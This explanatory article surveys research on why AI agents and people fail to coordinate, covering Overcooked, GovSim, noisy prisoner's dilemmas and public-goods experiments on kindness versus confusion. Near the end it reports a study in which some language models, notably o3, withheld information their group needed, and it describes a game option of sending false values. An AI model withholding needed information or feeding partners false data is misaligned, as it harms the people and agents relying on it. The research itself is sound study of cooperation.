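Hayler and colleagues got better results in this game by telling agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. But robots clearing a table need some arbitrary rule. In the ball tests, agents given the same instruction averaged a success rate of only 53 per cent.

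Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, but Hayler and colleagues found mixed results. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

### The lake and the kitchen without conversation

*Theory of Scene* also tests its method in GovSim, with the conversations removed. Averaged over the three versions of the game, the five agents together harvested 207 of a possible 600 units when they predicted one another and 400 when they read the division of labour from the scene. In the lake version, the total rose from 357 to 550 tons.

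These gains are harder to interpret than those with the balls, because GovSim is a social dilemma. An agent that expects the others to fish heavily may rush to take its share first out of fear rather than miscoordination. The new method also includes an instruction to take only one's share of a contested resource, so it may have affected the agents' willingness to cooperate as well as their skill.

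When the researchers removed the part of the prompt about roles, the average harvest fell to 242 units, because the agents divided the whole stock among themselves instead of the half it could replace. This mistake would explain catches of exactly 20 tons at the lake. Even with the full prompt, some groups managed the pasture or the river well for months, then made the same mistake and ruined it in a single month.

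With the ordinary reasoning prompt, some shepherds asked for half of the pasture in the first month, which would be sustainable for a lone shepherd. They kept asking for half as the researchers increased the group from 5 agents to 100. These agents had calculated a sustainable harvest but forgotten to divide it among the group, although a request for 50 of the 100 hectares looks even greedier than one for 20.

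The third test was Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen and only one can use each station at a time. Agents that predicted each other delivered an average of 3.1 dishes per game, 1.41 times as many as agents with the ordinary reasoning prompt. Agents that used the new method delivered 3.7, or 1.67 times as many as those with the ordinary prompt. Adding the instructions about roles and tasks to the prediction method closed almost the whole gap between it and the new method in Overcooked, but not in the lake test. In Overcooked, the recipe already sets the order of the work, so the agents have less to agree on.

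### When a collision looks like competition

An observer who sees two robots reach for the same red ball, fail, and try again will probably conclude that they are competing for it. Even *Theory of Scene* calls the light balls "Competitive" targets, although the robots collect them for the team. People misjudge each other in similar ways. *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001) studied a coordination game in which large groups rarely reach the best outcome. Players attributed the results to the quality of their leader, although group size was the main cause.

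An observer who takes the two robots for rivals because they reach for the same ball could first check the payoffs. If a ball counts for the team whoever picks it up, neither robot gains by beating the other to it. The observer could also watch the same robots with balls too heavy for one robot to lift, where their habit of reaching for the same ball would look like teamwork.

The researchers ran a more direct test by changing the order in which one robot saw the balls. With the ordinary reasoning prompt, reversing that robot's list raised success with light balls from 40.7 to 94.7 per cent and lowered success with heavy balls from 96.7 per cent to zero, although the robots' goals and payoffs hadn't changed. Each robot had mostly been reaching for a ball near the top of its list, and after the reversal the lists no longer began with the same ball. A robot that wanted the red ball for itself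 would have gone after it wherever it appeared on the list.

If the order can't be changed, one robot could announce which ball it will take before either moves. A teammate that understood the rules would then reach for a different light ball, while a rival that wanted the announced one would still try to get it.

Miscoordination can also look like a refusal to act. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two self-driving Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually take the opening, but two cars that both yield will block the road. Almost any shared rule about who goes first would have prevented this.

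## Weak modelling of partners in Overcooked

The robots clearing a table only had to pick a ball at each step. Two cooks in one kitchen have to work around each other for hundreds of steps, and each does better if it can predict what the other will do next. Partner modelling is the ability to form and update predictions of what another agent knows, wants and will do. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which weak partner modelling hurts performance.

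To make onion soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. In each step a cook can move one square, stay put or use whatever it is facing. If both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains.

### One score for both cooks

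Every soup earns both cooks 20 points, whoever serves it, and no action reduces the score, so a cook gains nothing by standing idle. The best plan for a selfish cook is therefore also the best plan for the team, and selfishness can't explain a poor score.

This holds only if the players are trying to score points. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, have no other goal, but people may. When Carroll and colleagues paired people with trained agents, many participants mainly watched the agent or got in its way, and the researchers suspected that these participants were trying to find out when it would fail. A language model learns about the score from its instructions, which it could misunderstand.

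The game has five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fetch onions, the other to serve soup |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other on a circular path |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them around it |

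### Training with copies and training with people

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This method has produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In cooperative games, a partner's mistakes can hurt it, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two versions of a small game. In the competitive version, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for a shared payoff of 8, but the human takes the wrong turn and both get 1.

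They compared self-play agents with an agent that imitated recorded human games and with one that had learned to work alongside such an imitator. Each agent then cooked with a stand-in for a human, a second imitator trained on separate recordings. The table gives scores for four of the kitchens, as reported in *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023). Scores with the stand-in are averages over the two starting positions.

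| Kitchen | Two self-play copies | Imitator with stand-in | Agent trained with a human model, with stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 199 | 107 | 160 |
| Coordination Ring | 191 | 65 | 128 |
| Forced Coordination | 152 | 26 | 68 |
| Counter Circuit | 122 | 41 | 64 |

When paired with the stand-in, the self-play agents struggled to match even the imitator. Some drop from their scores with copies of themselves was unavoidable, because the stand-in was a weaker cook than a self-play agent. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the stand-in. That pair scored less than two copies of a self-play agent but far more than a self-play agent and the stand-in, so the stand-in's weakness explains only part of the drop.

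They then had 60 people play all five kitchens, with each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than agents trained only with other AI agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers discarded 41 broken or deliberately uncooperative games. With the uncooperative games included, its advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People probably adapted to the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do.

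### A collision in the ring

Self-play agents in the Coordination Ring usually played as if both cooks would travel in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no preferred direction. If an agent that always goes clockwise meets a person coming the other way, both try to step forward and block each other. The agent had little chance to learn to turn back, because its partners in training had kept to the same direction, so it keeps trying to step forward until the person gives way.

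The agent looks like a bully to the person, but each blocked step sets the agent back as much as the person. The agent trained with a human model was more flexible. It insisted on the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect a soup, but usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

Agents could also look lazy. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup that never came from the top pot. During training, some agents came closer to free-riding. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never became good cooks and let the model earn the points alone, though they would have earned more by helping. They had settled into a mediocre routine that small changes didn't improve, and Carroll and colleagues fixed this by starting the training with self-play.

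Sometimes the partner wants something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent had trained with a varied pool of partners, but all of them had tried to maximise the score. The agent ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. A partner model that assumes everyone wants the highest score would miss a preference like this.

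### Strange partners or strange situations?

A new partner also leaves the kitchen in states that an agent has never seen, so the agent could fail without mispredicting anyone. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters, trained agents might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even though they had all the skills to make another soup.

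To measure how much this mattered, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play. They trained another ten the same way, but started each game from a situation that had come up when agents from different training runs played together. The second group therefore practised in unfamiliar situations, but still only with copies of themselves.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with a copy | Ordinary training: with a stranger | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
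|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts almost removed the loss in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures with new partners in the original game come from unfamiliar situations, which makes the game a poor test of coordination. But agents in the Coordination Ring still lost 71 points with a new partner, possibly because the two had clashing habits about which way to go.

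Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and had some evidence against it. They tested a planner, a program that computes the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step and then plans again. The planner can handle any situation in the kitchen, but its score with the stand-in was far below what was possible. Its plans were based on a partner that moved as efficiently as possible, and the stand-in was much slower. The score recovered when the researchers gave the planner an exact model of the stand-in. This is the clearest case of a bad partner model causing the failure, though the researchers could run the test in only two kitchens. With an approximate human model, the planner did worse because it got stuck in loops.

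The two findings are compatible, since an agent can lack both experience and an accurate partner model, and neither problem is selfishness. Another experiment suggests that practice with a wider range of partners also helps agents cooperate with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle different conventions and tested it with 25 people in the Coordination Ring. On average, they scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, which was not true of any of the other agents.

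### What language models get wrong

Language models are trained on text about kitchens and people, whereas self-play agents start from nothing. Agashe and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo, paired with a copy of itself, beat the trained agents in three of the five kitchens. With the human stand-in, it averaged 160 points in Cramped Room, 150 in the Coordination Ring, 100 in Forced Coordination and 120 in Counter Circuit. These averages match or beat those of the agent trained with a human model, although each comes from only two games. The model chose actions such as fetching an onion, and ordinary software handled the individual steps, which left the model with less of the work of avoiding collisions.

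To find out which abilities the models lacked, Agashe and colleagues wrote 66 scenarios from Overcooked and three other cooperative games. Each came with three multiple-choice questions:

- Environment comprehension asks about the situation itself, such as what the layout allows.
- Partner reasoning asks what the partner intends or needs.
- Joint planning asks for the best next action.

In one scenario, a cook is about to put the third onion in the pot, and the model has to decide what the other cook should do. The partner questions are about what a particular partner is doing, whereas the correct answer to the belief test in the lake game was always an equal share.

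GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80 per cent of the environment questions correctly and also did well on partner reasoning. But no model reached 40 per cent on joint planning, and some did worse than random guessing. Understanding the kitchen and the partner was evidently not enough to choose a suitable action. GPT-4-turbo could still play Overcooked well because the scenarios were deliberately difficult, and most moves in the game follow from what is visible in the kitchen.

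GPT-4-turbo's weakness showed more clearly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and have to interpret each other's hints. It scored 13.3 points, while agents trained for the game scored about 24. Without a separate step for interpreting the partner's actions, its score fell to 10.3.

### Asking for help

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests pairs of cooks on tasks that require cooperation. The two cooks have different equipment and share only a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe. They can talk, and each has to ask the other for whatever it can't do itself. GPT-4o, the best of ten models, completed 94 per cent of tasks at the easiest of six levels, 34 per cent at the fourth and 4 per cent at the hardest. Ten people who tried the same tasks did almost perfectly at every level.

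Sun and colleagues compared what each cook did with a reference list of the actions needed. If the list has *m* actions, the cook took *n*, and it completed the first *D* on the list in the right order, its score is

(1 + β²)*D* / (*m* + β²*n*), with β = 0.95.

A cook that completes a ten-step list in ten actions scores 1, while one that needs fifteen actions scores about 0.81. A request for help counts as correct if carrying it out would raise the partner's score, and a response counts as correct if it actually raises that score.

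Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at making them. Responses also tended to go wrong when the request was wrong. A dish could therefore fail because one cook asked for the wrong thing and the other did as asked, which is hard to call unwillingness by either cook.

The researchers then looked at where in a recipe the mistakes occurred. Four models did well on the first joint action and worse on later ones. Listing each action separately in the recipe helped, but accuracy still declined as the task went on. When the researchers moved a later action to the start of the recipe, most of the decline disappeared. The models could perform the action but lost track of when it was needed. A model that didn't want to help would have had no reason to help more at the beginning.

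Teams can also complete dishes despite poor teamwork. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measured how much people and AI agents in Overcooked relied on each other's actions. Teams with high scores often relied on each other very little, so a good score may mean that the cooks worked in parallel rather than together.

*Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, looked for the same problem in teams of language models. It added kitchens to Collab-Overcooked in which either cook could finish the dish alone but cooperating saved time. Across three model families, teams that completed most of their tasks still repeated work and answered requests late or not at all. The cooks share a score, so a cook that ignores a request hurts its own score too, even though ignoring it looks like indifference. Results also depended strongly on which models were paired and which role each played. Prompts that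 made the models reason about their partner improved some measures but didn't reliably remove these problems. In *Theory of Scene*, agents in Overcooked likewise gained more from working out a division of labour than from predicting each other.

### Results for the newest models

Models from different companies can misjudge each other even in a very simple task. Hayler and colleagues paired Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 in the game where a light has to signal a cat or a dog. Gemini consistently used the light to mean a cat, which worked well when it played with copies of itself, but GPT-5.2 reasoned that the light naturally meant a dog.

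In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues revisited the question with stronger models and a different method. Each model had two hours to write a program that controls the cooks. It was told to make the program work well with independently written ones, but it had no access to programs from other runs. It could test its program with copies of itself, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test against. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs in OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' harder version of the game, in which cooks see only part of the kitchen and may not know the recipe. In some layouts, they have to agree on a convention while they play.

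The table shows average scores with a partner from a separate run of the same method or model. Scores can be negative.

| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with varied starts | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the recipe, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Showing the recipe, wide | 40 | 60 | 211 | 203 |
| Signalling reliably, simple | −55 | −17 | 137 | 134 |
| Signalling reliably, ring | −12 | −16 | 150 | 130 |
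| Agreeing during play, simple | −81 | −55 | 155 | 172 |
| Agreeing during play, wide | −30 | −12 | 177 | 218 |

In most layouts, the programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did almost as well with these partners as with copies of themselves. They also worked well with each other's programs. When a partner departed from a convention, some programs detected this and switched to a new one. Programs by weaker models scored lower.

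GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts when asked, so it probably hadn't memorised their solutions. Both models also did well in two new kitchens. But language models learn from similar texts and may therefore write similar programs, and Chirra and colleagues did not test the cooks with human partners. In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 19.3 when paired with bots trained on human games, about the same as the best earlier method.

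When the researchers asked the models to maximise their score with a copy instead, the stronger models scored higher with copies but lost more with other partners. A program that works badly with strangers may therefore come from a model that could have written a better partner but was told to do something else. An evaluator should check what the model was trying to do before concluding that it lacked the skill.

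GPT-6 Astra did much worse in *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), a test published in October. The model directs both cooks from pictures of the kitchen, with a separate call for each. It completed 35 per cent of the orders, more than any other model and more than a scripted program that knew where everything was (21 per cent). Each call included what the other cook was doing and where it was heading, so poor prediction of an independent partner can't be the main problem. The model had to read the pictures and schedule the work, with its reasoning set to low effort. *DuoCook* and OvercookedV2 therefore measure different skills, even though both involve two cooks and a shared score.

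### When a mistake looks like defection

A misjudged move in Overcooked wastes a few steps, but one mistake can do much more damage when players can retaliate. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. Both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. They would cooperate forever if neither made a mistake.

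Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, study games with noise, where a player has a small chance of doing the opposite of what it intended. Suppose Alice and Bob each copy the other's last move, and Alice defects by accident. Bob defects in the next round while Alice cooperates, and they keep alternating. Each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, so their average falls from 3 to 2.5. A second accident could restore cooperation or lead both to defect. If accidents keep happening, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if they chose by tossing coins.

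Misreading has the same effect. If Bob mistakes Alice's cooperation for a defection, he retaliates, and his defection looks unprovoked to her. Both want to cooperate, but each believes the other defected first. Someone who saw only their moves would find a defection in every round and might think both players were selfish.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare three remedies:

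- A generous player sometimes lets a defection pass. If both players forgive one defection in three, an accident leads to two retaliations on average.
- A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own accidental defection and doesn't strike back.
- A player using the strategy called Pavlov switches its choice whenever its last payoff was low.

The table follows an accidental defection by Alice in the first round, with Alice's move listed before Bob's (C for cooperate, D for defect).

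| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well with partners who haven't adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even more effectively with partners who have. But contrition only works if a player knows it made a mistake. If Bob misreads Alice's move, neither of them sees anything to make up for, so contrition doesn't help, though generosity and Pavlov still can. However, a partner who defects on purpose will take advantage of generosity. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, even GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that its partner could make mistakes.

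### What a shared score leaves open

Failure in Overcooked shows that an agent can lack the skill to cooperate, but not that it would be willing to cooperate if helping reduced its own reward. Even a selfish cook helps its partner in this game, because both receive the same points. Success therefore isn't evidence of a cooperative disposition either, for the programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 or for the self-play agents.

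Suppose only the cook who served a soup earned the points. A cook who could only pass ingredients over the counter would then be working entirely for the other's benefit. If it stopped passing them, it might have lost track of the recipe, or it might not have cared about earning points for someone else. A good record in the ordinary game, where the cooks share the points, would show only that it knew how to help.

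## Confusion and misperception in human experiments

Two cooks who share their points have no reason to exploit each other. In the 1990s, researchers who study people found a simpler way to eliminate that reason by removing the other players.

### Sole owners who overfish

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. The participants included boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers. Each managed the stock alone, with exclusive rights to it. On average, they built up 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level.

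A sole owner bears all the losses from overfishing, because any fish he leaves in the sea are still his next year. The plan that is best for him is therefore also best for the fishery. He has nobody to exploit, fear or coordinate with, so he only has to decide how many boats to buy and how much to catch. If he still overfishes, greed at others' expense can't be the reason. Impatience might explain some of the fishing, but it doesn't fit well with buying too many boats, which cost money now and earn it back over years.

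In *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, Moxnes (2012) compares the mistake to filling a glass through a funnel. Someone who watches only the glass will turn off the tap when the glass is full, and the water still in the funnel will make it overflow. In the fishery, the boats are the funnel and the fish stock is the glass. The participants' purchases fitted a simple rule of buying more boats as long as profits were growing. When they should have stopped, they could see large and rising profits but had only uncertain information about how fast the fish were breeding. By the time the catch showed that they had too many boats, they had already paid for them.

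Moxnes points out that the resulting surplus of boats and tough quotas resemble what happened in Norwegian and other fisheries. Someone observing a real fishery in that state would probably blame competition between the owners. The experiment shows that misperception alone can produce the same pattern, though real fisheries may suffer from both.

In another of the experiments Moxnes describes, high-school students tried to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre in a drinking simulator. They overshot it by 86 per cent on average, because alcohol in the stomach keeps entering the blood after a person stops drinking. They had an explicit target, so a taste for drinking is unlikely to explain the excess.

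### Too many reindeer

The errors were much more costly in Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*. Over 12 simulated years, 48 people set reindeer quotas in a simulation of West Finnmark, Norway, where earlier overgrazing had badly depleted the lichen that reindeer eat. Their goal was to maximise income over an unlimited future. All of them allowed too many reindeer. On average they earned 29 per cent of the income they could have had, and half earned less than 10 per cent.

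Moxnes concludes that most participants saw the problem as static, with the amount of lichen depending directly on the current number of reindeer. Suppose the lichen grows by 10 tons a year and the herd eats 15. A manager who sees the problem this way cuts the herd by a fifth, so that it eats 12 tons, and expects the lichen to recover. The lichen keeps shrinking because the herd still eats more than grows back. The manager may conclude that the cut was pointless and hesitate to make another. This hesitation could look to an observer like reluctance to give up income.

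Moxnes gave half of the participants exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level of abundance. They earned 509 million kroner on average, compared with 175 million for the others, but 509 million was only 43 per cent of what was possible. A description of how the lichen system works had no significant effect. Even the more successful participants seem to have relied on a rule of thumb, lowering the quota when the lichen shrank and raising it when the lichen grew, with a delay of about a year and a half.

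Letting people experiment with the system may help more than describing it. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated Moxnes's later reindeer experiments and added an interactive model of lichen growth to the instructions. The results suggest that participants misperceived the dynamics less, starting with their first attempt.

### Mistakes that look like kindness

In a public-goods game, like the one Teo gave to language models, players put money into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among them. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

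In public goods games, people usually contribute about half of their money in the first round and less in later rounds. Many economists took this as evidence that people care about others or about fairness. But nobody can contribute less than zero, so a selfish player who makes a mistake can only contribute too much. *Children's Altruism in Public Good* warns that any such mistake therefore looks like altruism. Players who chose their contributions at random would give half of their money on average, about as much as real players give in the first round.

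Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. In each of ten rounds, every player joined a new group of five and received 60 tokens. Keeping a token earned the player one cent, while contributing it earned every member of the group, including the player, half a cent. Contributing a token therefore cost the player half a cent and gave the other four members two cents in total.

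Forty people played this ordinary game. Another 40 made the same decisions, but Andreoni paid them by how their earnings ranked in the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. The five payments always added up to $4, so contributions could not make the group richer, and whoever contributed most came last. Anyone who still contributed had probably misunderstood the game. A third set of 40 people saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, to check whether seeing the ranks alone changed behaviour.

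The table shows the percentage of players who contributed anything at all.

| Round | Ordinary game | Ranks shown, ordinary pay | Paid by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| 5 | 75 | 65 | 20 |
| 10 | 55 | 35 | 7.5 |
| Average of all ten | 72.3 | 56.8 | 25.5 |

Andreoni attributed the contributions of players paid by rank to confusion. Players who saw their ranks but were paid as in the ordinary game contributed more, and he attributed the difference to kindness. Averaged over the rounds, confusion accounted for 33 per cent of decisions to contribute in the ordinary game and kindness for 43 per cent. The other 23 per cent, which disappeared when players were shown their ranks, could have been either. He summarised this as about half kindness and half confusion. The split is less clear if we count tokens instead of decisions, since nearly half of the tokens contributed in the ordinary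 game could have been either.

The share due to confusion fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last, so an experiment with only one round would have measured mostly confusion. The method can also misclassify kindness as confusion. One player who was paid by rank contributed nothing for the first half of the game, then contributed everything to "give others a chance".

### Computers as partners

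In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 20 students play in groups of four and another 32 each play with three computers, so that no other person could benefit from their contributions. These 32 knew that their partners were computers and that they couldn't affect the computers' contributions. They saw the computers' total before making each decision.

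Players contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6 per cent when they played with computers. If they were equally confused in both cases, confusion accounts for 28.6/52.8, or 54 per cent, of contributions in the game with people.

Over the ten rounds, contributions fell from 46 to 14 per cent when subjects played with computers, but only from 62 to 51 per cent when they played with people. On the same assumption, the part due to social motives grew from 16 to 37 percentage points while confusion declined. Andreoni had suggested that contributions fall because kind players become frustrated when others don't return their kindness, but Houser and Kurzban found little sign of this. However, they studied only five groups of people, and these groups were unusually cooperative.

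The estimate of confusion could be wrong in either direction. Seeing the computers' total in advance may have made the game easier to understand, which would make the estimate too low. Some players may have contributed to save the experimenter money or to avoid looking greedy, and their contributions would be counted as confusion.

Earlier researchers had divided players of public-goods games into selfish free riders and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do and supposedly care about fairness. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West challenged the idea that the game reveals different types of people by having people play with computers. They found the same types, although a computer can't benefit from fairness. They also found that people who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more. In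 *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Oxford University's announcement of the study, Burton-Chellew says many conditional cooperators seem to think that "being generous towards others will make them money".

In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022), a later study of 845 people, 76 per cent of players were conditional cooperators when playing with people and 69 per cent when playing with computers. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people but contributed nothing with computers, as we would expect of someone who cared about fairness and understood the game. The average contribution was 6.8 with people and 6.0 with computers. By Houser and Kurzban's method, confusion would account for about 88 per cent of contributions.

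This figure is much higher than 54 per cent, perhaps partly because the researchers used the strategy method, in which players state in advance how much they would contribute for each amount the others might contribute. Such a list may suggest to players that their answers ought to vary. Default answers also affected players' choices. With computers as partners, 30 per cent were free riders when the default contribution was zero, compared with 2 per cent when it was everything.

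### What players learn from their earnings

The decline in contributions gives another way to test for confusion. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) had 616 people play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, depending on their group, players saw only what the others had contributed, only their own earnings, both, or neither.

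A player who understands the game can calculate their earnings from the contributions, so showing the earnings as well should make no difference. A player who is disappointed by others' selfishness only needs to see what the others contributed. But contributions declined more when players saw their earnings, and the decline was 1.7 percentage points per round faster for players who saw only earnings than for those who saw only contributions. This suggests that many players were discovering that contributing cost them money. Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using the results of 237 published games.

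A more extreme control hides the existence of other players. Live Science describes an experiment in which researchers told players only that they could put money into a black box and that a mathematical equation would determine how much they got back. They put in about as much as people contributed in the standard game. Because they didn't know that anyone else could benefit, kindness can't explain their contributions, though curiosity about the box might explain some of them.

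### Do social preferences remain?

Other researchers have tried to remove confusion and see whether people still contribute. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told about half of their 93 participants that contributing nothing would maximise their own income and contributing everything would maximise the group's, and explained why. Over ten rounds, these participants contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 points, compared with 9.1 for those who received ordinary instructions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that confusion was unlikely to explain cooperation.

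People who had just read that they would earn more by giving nothing still contributed 7.5 points, which is hard to dismiss. But the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial role for confusion. Without adjustment for other measures, it could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect that accounted for a third of contributions. The additional explanation also didn't significantly improve participants' answers to questions about the game, so much of their confusion may have remained.

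Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly before they played. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types differed. The researchers attribute the difference to social preferences. They suggest that contributions to computers may come from social norms, because people bring habits of sharing into a game where sharing benefits nobody.

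Whether the training worked depends on how we measure understanding. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units in total, and at most 4 per cent got it wrong. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment failed the question that Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used in 2016, which asks whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings in a single round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, because that amount is always zero.

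Strømland and colleagues suggest that some participants believed their own contribution could influence the others in the same round. Participants may also have learned that contributing zero is best when the others contribute 30 without realising that it is best whatever the others contribute. Strømland and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,042 people in which about 40 per cent failed a question like Wang's, even after passing a quiz.

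In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues could not show that better training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary training. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing a new experiment, but it doesn't help us interpret the many experiments in which players were confused.

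Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, varied the incentives and found that players who closely matched others' contributions did so only when it made the group better off. This is evidence for social motives, because someone who matched out of confusion would have no reason to make that distinction.

The dispute is less settled than the titles of these papers suggest. People contribute when playing with computers even after careful instruction, so researchers can't treat every contribution as a sign of kindness. People also tend to contribute more when other people benefit, which general confusion about the payoffs doesn't explain. Researchers haven't agreed on what share of contributions is due to confusion, and they may never agree, since it changes with the instructions, the number of rounds and how players enter their decisions. They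 also disagree about whether contributing to a computer is a mistake or a habit of following social norms.

### Which way a mistake pushes the result

A mistake can make players look either more or less cooperative than they are. In a public-goods game, a selfish player can only err by contributing too much, while a player who wants the group to earn as much as possible should contribute everything, so can only err by contributing too little. Fosgaard and Wengström report that people make both kinds of mistake. In an earlier experiment, Fosgaard and other colleagues paid participants to answer six questions about what was best for themselves and what was best for the group, and found substantial confusion about both. The amount of confusion changed when the researchers described the same game as taking from the pot instead of giving to it.

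In the sole-owner experiments, mistakes mostly led to overuse. *Misperceptions of Global Climate Change* describes earlier work on renewable resources in which people were systematically biased toward overuse. Testing more people wouldn't remove such a bias, because their errors don't cancel out.

In other games, errors can cancel out and hide the confusion. Suppose each player would earn most by taking 18 tokens from a shared resource, but half of the players take 8 and the other half take 28. The average is 18, as we would expect from competent selfish players, even though no player took 18. Andreoni warned that when the selfish choice lies between the extremes, researchers could overestimate how well participants understand the incentives.

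Researchers therefore need to measure comprehension separately from cooperation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin had participants play one round with computers before the main game and another after it, which also showed how much they had learned. Questions can also help if they cover both the player's own interest and the group's, and test the general rule as well as a specific case. Even then, people who answer correctly may not work out the best choice when they play, as happened with Llama-3-70B in the lake scenario.

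## Experiments that separate skill from willingness

Researchers can test whether an agent lacks skill or willingness by doing part of its job for it and seeing whether the rest goes well. Yadav, Black and Sourbut did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using eight language models in a game where they lost nothing by helping others. They concluded that some models lacked the competence to do the work, while three others held back information that their group needed. Their evidence for withholding is strong only for OpenAI's o3.

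### A game in which sharing is free

Ten copies of a model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with ten of them. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces chosen at random. Once an agent holds all four, it can submit the task to earn $10,000 and receive a new task.

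On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds each piece, so the agent knows whom to ask. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task at no cost to the sender.

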